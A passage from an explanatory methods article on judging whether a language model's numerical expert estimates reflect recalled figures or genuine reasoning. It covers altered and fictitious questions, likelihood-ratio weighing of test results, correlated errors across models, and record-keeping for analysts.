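Zou and Liu more subtly changed the quantity they asked for. A feature's effect can look quite different when other features are held fixed. For example, adjusting for nitrogen dioxide greatly lowers the estimated risk from fine particles. The regression needs these adjusted effects, but the models tended to give each feature's effect on its own.

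The researchers therefore gave Gemini the correlations between all the features and told it to hold the others fixed. On Californian house prices, the correlation between its answers and the unadjusted effects barely changed, falling from 0.977 to 0.970. This would be expected if the model were recalling familiar associations, such as that homes cost more in richer areas, but also if it could identify the right calculation but not carry it out. Adjusting eight effects for one another is a long calculation to do in a response with one sentence per feature.

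A model's explanation can reflect a change in the question even when its answer stays the same. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 made safety decisions. When the researchers raised the probability of harm, the increase appeared in 92 to 97 per cent of the model's rationales, but the decision changed in only 30 per cent of cases. Some of the unchanged decisions may still have been right, because a higher risk does not always cross the threshold for acting. An estimate has no such threshold, so an analyst who changes the starting level should check the new number rather than rely on the explanation's mention of the change.

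### Familiar documents with invented facts

Most elicitation gives the expert a dossier, so it matters whether a model reads familiar and unfamiliar dossiers differently. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason* with the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They wrote 12 questions about each, then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and quantities in its sentences.

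Nine models answered the 1,200 original questions and the 12,000 fictitious ones, with the document provided each time. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the facts, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, a statistically significant drop for every model. Accuracy generally fell most on questions that called for inference rather than arithmetic or dates. Over all the questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent.

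Tighidet and colleagues found the real-world answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of wrong answers to the reasoning questions, so the result is not explained by models ignoring the fictitious document and giving the real-world answer. Familiarity helped the models in some other way, which the study does not identify.

Part of the drop may have little to do with reasoning, because accuracy also fell for all nine models, and significantly for six, on questions that only required finding a changed fact stated in the text. Unfamiliar names may be harder to keep track of.

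Extra reasoning did not remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 3.1 points between real and fictitious documents at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 points at medium and high effort. A version of OLMo 3 that writes a chain of thought was more accurate than one that does not, but its gap was 2.4 points larger.

This is fairly reassuring for an analyst with a good dossier. When the document contained the facts, models rarely gave a remembered answer that contradicted it. The result does not carry over to a direct prompt, where the model's memory is the only source of facts.

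### Problems that no text answers

The last version uses questions whose answers the model can't have stored. One way to do this is to use events after its training cutoff. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 sales of New York homes from 20 May to 30 June 2026, after Gemini's cutoff of January 2025. With a sample of 20 sales, Gemini's priors reduced the prediction error by 5.8 per cent compared with the best prior centred on zero. The advantage shrank to 2.2 per cent with 50 sales and was gone with 100.

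Zou and Liu say that their test does not rule out the model remembering how size or location affected prices in earlier years. The gain was also uneven. Gemini's priors brought the estimated coefficients 25 per cent closer to their true values, but the advantage in prediction almost vanished when the researchers left out unusual properties. New York was the clearest success among their main datasets. On 18 further problems, chosen by a fixed rule, Gemini's priors clearly helped on six and clearly hurt on four.

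A stricter test is to invent a problem whose answer follows from a known law. The researchers made three, about the pressure drop along a pipe, the speed at which small particles sink through a fluid, and a firm's costs. They described each setting and the range of every variable but never gave the formula, and they added variables that had no effect. No text contains the right coefficients, because these depend on ranges the researchers made up.

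Gemini gave the correct sign for every variable that mattered and a mean of exactly zero for every one that did not. Its means correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the coefficients implied by the formulas. The magnitudes were much less accurate. When the variables were named, Gemini's answers were only 35 to 54 per cent closer to the best-fitting coefficients than the near-zero answers it gave without names. With a sample of 20, its priors improved predictions on two of the problems, by 5.4 and 7.2 per cent, and made no real difference on the third.

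Zou and Liu conclude that the model contributes reasoning about signs and zeros but not about magnitudes. That is a fair summary for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though some of the signs need very little reasoning. For example, it is textbook physics that particles sink more slowly in a thicker fluid. The magnitudes are a harder test because the model has to combine the law with the stated ranges. The equivalent in the air-pollution case would be a model that correctly answers that cleaner air saves lives and that population size doesn't affect the percentage, but gives the percentage as 4 instead of 2.3.

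A stronger model with room to calculate would probably do better. GPT-6 Astra's results in *TheoPhysEval* suggest this, since those calculations also required applying known theory to new conditions. But nobody has reported results on the three derivable problems for a model that strong, so we don't know whether the gap between signs and magnitudes persists when models estimate effects.

### Errors that survive rewording

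The easiest way to change a question is to reword it, but Zou and Liu show that a stable answer proves little. The errors in the models' means had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated runs, the two companies' models and different wordings of the prompt. The average of 20 Gemini answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer. On one set of Californian data, the distance from the true coefficients was 1.15 with one answer and 1.16 with twenty.

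Some of the agreement seems to come from models reusing familiar numbers. Of the means the researchers collected, 98 per cent were multiples of 0.05, and 306 sets of answers contained only 28 different values. The researchers call these values "stylized textbook magnitudes". Adding random amounts to undo the rounding left the correlations almost unchanged, so rounding did not cause the shared errors.

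On the Californian data, the models' errors were correlated mainly because the models tended to give each feature's effect on its own. When the researchers subtracted the part of the error due to this tendency, the correlations between models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. A panel of models can therefore agree closely because they all answered the same question, which was slightly different from the one they were asked.

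Rewording is still worth doing because it sometimes exposes a fragile answer. A model wrote 20 wordings for the New York problem. Most gave similar results, but the distance from the true coefficients ranged from 0.45 to 1.22. An analyst who used only the worst wording would have had a prior further from the truth than a prior of all zeros, which was 0.68 away.

### Checking that the altered question is fair

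A model may fail an altered question because it is harder or stranger than the original. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found that all the models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect at tracing the consequences of open-ended "what if" premises. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable laws govern the outcome. A wrong answer to "What if the UK had never burned coal?" would therefore be poor evidence that the model had merely recalled its answer to the original question.

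Wu and colleagues addressed this with a comprehension check, a much easier question that a model can answer only if it has understood the new conditions. For base nine, they asked for the next whole number after a given one, so the number after 8 should be 10. For the air-pollution question, the analyst can ask how many micrograms pollution has to fall by in the altered scenario. If the model answers three instead of six, it has misread the scenario, and its estimate is no evidence of how it reasons.

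The altered facts also have to make sense together. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each document so that totals still added up, events stayed in order and numbers stayed near realistic values. Fifteen people checked the results, and almost half of the AI-drafted questions and answers needed correction. A single question needs far less work, but an unrealistic value, such as a UK starting level of 300 µg/m³, could lead a model to treat the premise as false. An irrelevant edit, such as the population of 90 million, is a useful comparison. If that also changes the estimate, the model is reacting to the oddness of the question.

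Removing names raises a different objection, that it keeps the model from using knowledge it should be allowed to use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) argues that the names and numbers in company documents can be part of the context needed to interpret those documents. The panels run by Lorenz and Fritz also lost most of their accuracy without names. A human expert on air pollution would struggle too without knowing which country or pollutant the question concerned.

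As a control, the analyst can restore the facts without the name, by describing a country with the UK's pollution level, age structure and causes of death, and stating the relative risk. If the estimate returns to 2.3 per cent, it depended on those facts. If it returns only when she writes "UK", it is more likely that the model recalled a stored answer, although the name may carry other facts that she forgot to list.

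She can also replace the name with another one, as *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) does. This keeps the text natural but slightly distorts its meaning. Replacing all the names or none is better than replacing only some. In the experiment by Tighidet and colleagues, accuracy was lowest when about half of the names and numbers were fictitious, and partly recovered when all were. In a half-altered document, what the model remembers about the real names competes with what the text says about them.

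A third problem is that a model may recall 2.3 per cent and nudge it. Told that the air starts at 11, it might answer 3 per cent because dirtier air must mean a bigger benefit. The answer has moved in the right direction, so a test of direction alone would count it as reasoned. The analyst should work out the required answer beforehand and calculate how much of the required change the model made:

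(3.0 − 2.3) / (4.5 − 2.3) ≈ 0.32.

A value near 1 suggests that the model is reasoning, and a value near 0 suggests that it is repeating a figure. A value of about a third would be consistent with anchoring on a remembered number.

Extreme but realistic values make nudging easier to see. With a starting level of 5 µg/m³ the benefit has to be zero, which no small adjustment to 2.3 per cent will produce. A high starting level can also expose a model that scales up the remembered figure in proportion. At 11 µg/m³, doubling the unrounded figure gives 4.6 per cent and the formula gives 4.5, which are too close to tell apart. At 35 µg/m³, a realistic level for a heavily polluted city, scaling gives about 23 per cent and the formula gives 20.6. The question should state the log-linear assumption, because a model could otherwise reasonably choose another curve at that level.

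For many expert judgements, such as the share of the harm due to the particles themselves, no formula fixes how much the answer should change. The analyst can still alter the evidence in the dossier, for instance so that adjusting for nitrogen dioxide lowers the relative risk from 1.07 to 1.06 instead of 1.02. A reasoned estimate of the particles' own share should then rise considerably. Before running either version, she can ask a specialist to write down the expected direction and a rough range for the change, so that she doesn't judge the model's answer by whether it sounds plausible.

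## Weighing the test results together

If a model gives the same figure after a decisive fact changes, that suggests recall, but the model may instead have misread the new fact. The other checks are similarly inconclusive, so an analyst needs a way to combine the results into one probability. Forensic scientists and doctors do this with likelihood ratios.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of recall are the probability that the model recalled its answer divided by the probability that it reasoned. Odds of 1 to 1 mean 50 per cent, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a test result is

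P(result, if the answer was recalled) / P(result, if it was reasoned).

A ratio above 1 favours recall, and a ratio below 1 favours reasoning. The analyst multiplies her starting odds by the ratio to get her updated odds. In court, as *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes, the expert supplies the ratio and the judge or jury supplies the starting odds. An analyst has to supply both, but she should record them separately because a colleague may accept one and not the other.

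All the percentages in this table are illustrative:

| Test result | Recalled answers | Reasoned answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a real paper that contains its figure | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Figure does not move when a decisive fact changes | 60% | 12% | 5 |
| Figure moves part of the way | 32% | 8% | 4 |
| Figure moves by the required amount | 8% | 80% | 0.1 |

Suppose she starts from even odds. The model names a real paper that contains its figure, and the figure stays the same when she changes a decisive fact. The odds become 1 × 4 × 5, or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

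This multiplication assumes that the tests don't overlap. If she ran both in one conversation, a model that had reasoned out its first answer might keep that figure after finding it in a paper. If 30 per cent of such answers stayed the same instead of 12 per cent, the second ratio would be 60/30, or 2, and the odds would be 8 to 1, about 89 per cent. Separate conversations remove this cause of overlap, but a famous figure may still be both easier to cite and harder to override. *Honey authenticity*, on the forensic reporting of food tests, describes a cautious option for strongly correlated findings, counting only one of them. Here that would give 80 or 83 per cent, depending on which test is counted.

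The starting odds matter just as much. If the question concerns events after the training cutoff, she might start with odds of 1 to 19, a probability of 5 per cent. The same two results, if they didn't overlap, would then raise the probability of recall to only 51 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out default answers, which, like recalled ones, don't change. If the model gives the same figure for a very different pollutant, a default is a better explanation than recall.

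### When the results conflict

Now suppose that the model names a paper containing the figure 2.3 per cent, but correctly answers 4.5 per cent when the starting level is raised from 8 to 11 µg/m³. Starting from even odds, the first result multiplies the odds of recall by 4 and the second multiplies them by 0.1. The odds are then 0.4 to 1, a 29 per cent probability of recall.

That verdict depends heavily on the 8 per cent in the table's last row. The changed-question test shows that a model can derive an answer, but the model might still have recalled 2.3 for the familiar question and calculated 4.5 only for the altered one, because it had no stored answer to that. If 40 per cent of recalled answers came from models that could do this, the ratio would be 0.5 and the probability of recall would be 67 per cent.

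The analyst can also alter the question just enough to change the correct answer, so that the model should still recall the paper. With a starting level of 7.2, for example, the correct answer is 1.7 per cent, and a model that still gives 2.3 is probably relying on the paper.

The model may also report recalling a paper but give a figure that is not in it. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.2 of the published one. The ratio of 4 should therefore apply only when the paper contains the figure the model gave.

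### Estimating the ratios

Nobody appears to have published likelihood ratios for source questions or changed-question tests. In the school-maths experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how often models repeated an old answer after a number changed, but did not measure this separately for recalled and reasoned answers.

The nearest figures come from tests of whether a model has memorised a passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 from after its cutoff. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the others, a ratio of about 4.1. The corresponding ratio for failing to reproduce them is 92.46/98.16, or 0.94, so a failure is almost no evidence against memorisation.

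Small changes to such a test can greatly alter its ratio. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, had seven models complete competition problems newer than their training text. Given the first 80 per cent of a problem, they reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2 per cent of cases, but they never did so when given 60 per cent or less. Such problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. A figure like "2.3 per cent" is also short enough to match by chance.

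An analyst who uses one model often could estimate her own ratios. She might collect 50 questions whose answers were published well before the model's cutoff and 50 whose answers her organisation holds but has never published, matched for subject and difficulty. If the model cites a real paper containing its figure for 20 of the published questions and 5 of the unpublished ones, the ratio is 4, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.6 to 9.8.

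This estimate is probably too low, because a model may reason even when a published answer exists. Suppose that it recalled only half of the published answers, and that its reasoned answers behaved alike in both groups. If *r* is the percentage of recalled answers for which it names such a paper, then

40 = ½*r* + ½ × 10,

so *r* is 70 and the ratio is 7.

Until someone measures the ratios, she should try low and high values. In the example with two signs of recall, ratios of 2 and 2 give 80 per cent, while 8 and 10 give almost 99. That evidence supports "probably recalled", but "95 per cent" would be too precise.

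### Why repeated answers add little

If an analyst asks a model the same question 20 times and gets 2.3 per cent every time, she has learned almost nothing about where the figure came from. A model that recalls the figure will repeat it, and so will one that calculates it correctly.

The repetition is also weak evidence that the figure is accurate. By the earlier formula for answers with shared errors, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), 20 answers with an error correlation ρ of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent answers. More runs barely help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.95 is realistic, because it is within the range Zou and Liu measured for elicited priors.

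The Fermi study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, from November 2026, shows that averaging a model's answers helps little when they share about 91 per cent of their error variance. Fifteen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, in teams of 2 to 30 copies. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer of 1,000 has an error of 1 if the correct answer is 100.

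Averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7 per cent, and by 5.4 per cent at most. It would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 per cent if the answers to each question had been centred on the truth. Apart from their shared error, the answers varied independently, so the reduction was small because they clustered around the wrong number.

Mixing models helped a little. Two answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, which would make 30 such answers as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than single-model teams of the same models, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were fairly weak estimators, wrong by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 per cent of the questions.

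Stronger models also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes their nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

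Even this formula can make a panel look better than it is, because it uses only the correlations between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent.

Agreement between models can still help find correct answers, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can outperform a model trained to grade reasoning steps. It fails when the models share the wrong convention. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave the energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A panel could likewise agree on 2.3 per cent because every model assumed the question was about the effect after twenty years, when the analyst wanted the effect in the first year.

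### Origin and accuracy

An answer that a model recalled may be right or wrong. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered medical questions, and each did better on the questions it could reconstruct from memory. The average advantage was 7.4 percentage points with multiple-choice options and 14.5 without them. However, questions that are easy to reconstruct may also be easier to answer.

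Recall can become a disadvantage when the facts change. One riddle in *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Across 30 pairs of riddles, nine models without extended reasoning got 84.9 per cent of the originals right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. When a model had memorised more of a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

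The analyst therefore needs a separate check on accuracy. She can verify the inputs and arithmetic of a calculation, and for other judgements she can show the model evidence against its answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this second check on medical questions that a model had answered the same way all eight times. With HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, the evidence overturned 15.4 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.7 per cent of the right ones, so wrong answers were overturned at about four times the rate. In the main experiment, an instruction to play devil's advocate, without any evidence, overturned none of 746 answers. Because most wrong answers also stayed the same when the model saw the evidence, an unchanged answer is only weak support for its accuracy.

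With both verdicts, she can decide what to do:

| | Answer passes the accuracy checks | Answer fails them, or she cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probably recalled** | Cite the source and use its figure | Check whether the source applies to the new conditions; if not, recalculate or look elsewhere |
| **Probably reasoned** | Use the derivation and cite its inputs | Discard the answer, but keep any inputs she has verified |

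For example, a recalled figure of 1.7 per cent may come from a sound report that used COMEAP's old coefficient, in which case she can redo the calculation with the new one. A reasoned estimate of how much harm the particles themselves cause may depend on a share that the model assumed. If neither the dossier nor a specialist can support that share, she should discard the estimate.

If the person asking can verify a derivation herself, she can use it even when she is unsure whether the model recalled it or reasoned it out. The difference matters more when she plans to combine the answer with published data, since even a moderate chance of recall means she could count the same study twice.

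### What to record

Another person can check the verdict only if the analyst keeps enough of the evidence. Published studies often omit basic details. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of 52 studies of language testing, found that 31 reported their prompts only partly or not at all, and that 14 did not identify the model version. The version matters because companies can change a model without changing its name.

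*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, on AI dietary advice, lists most of what someone would need to reconstruct an answer. With additions for judging its origin, the record should contain:

- the provider, exact model version, training cutoff and date of each conversation;
- the system instructions, complete prompts and replies, in order;
- the settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and web search;
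- the evidence dossier, any retrieved sources and any human edits;
- every run, including those she left out, and how she combined them;
- the literature search, with its terms, date and closest published answers;
- the answer she expected to each changed question, written down before she asked it;
- the starting odds, the reason for each ratio and any allowance for overlap;
- the separate verdicts on origin and accuracy, and what she did with the answer.

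A colleague can then replace any ratio she disagrees with and recalculate the odds. If the company has withdrawn the model, she can still check the sources and arithmetic but cannot run new tests.
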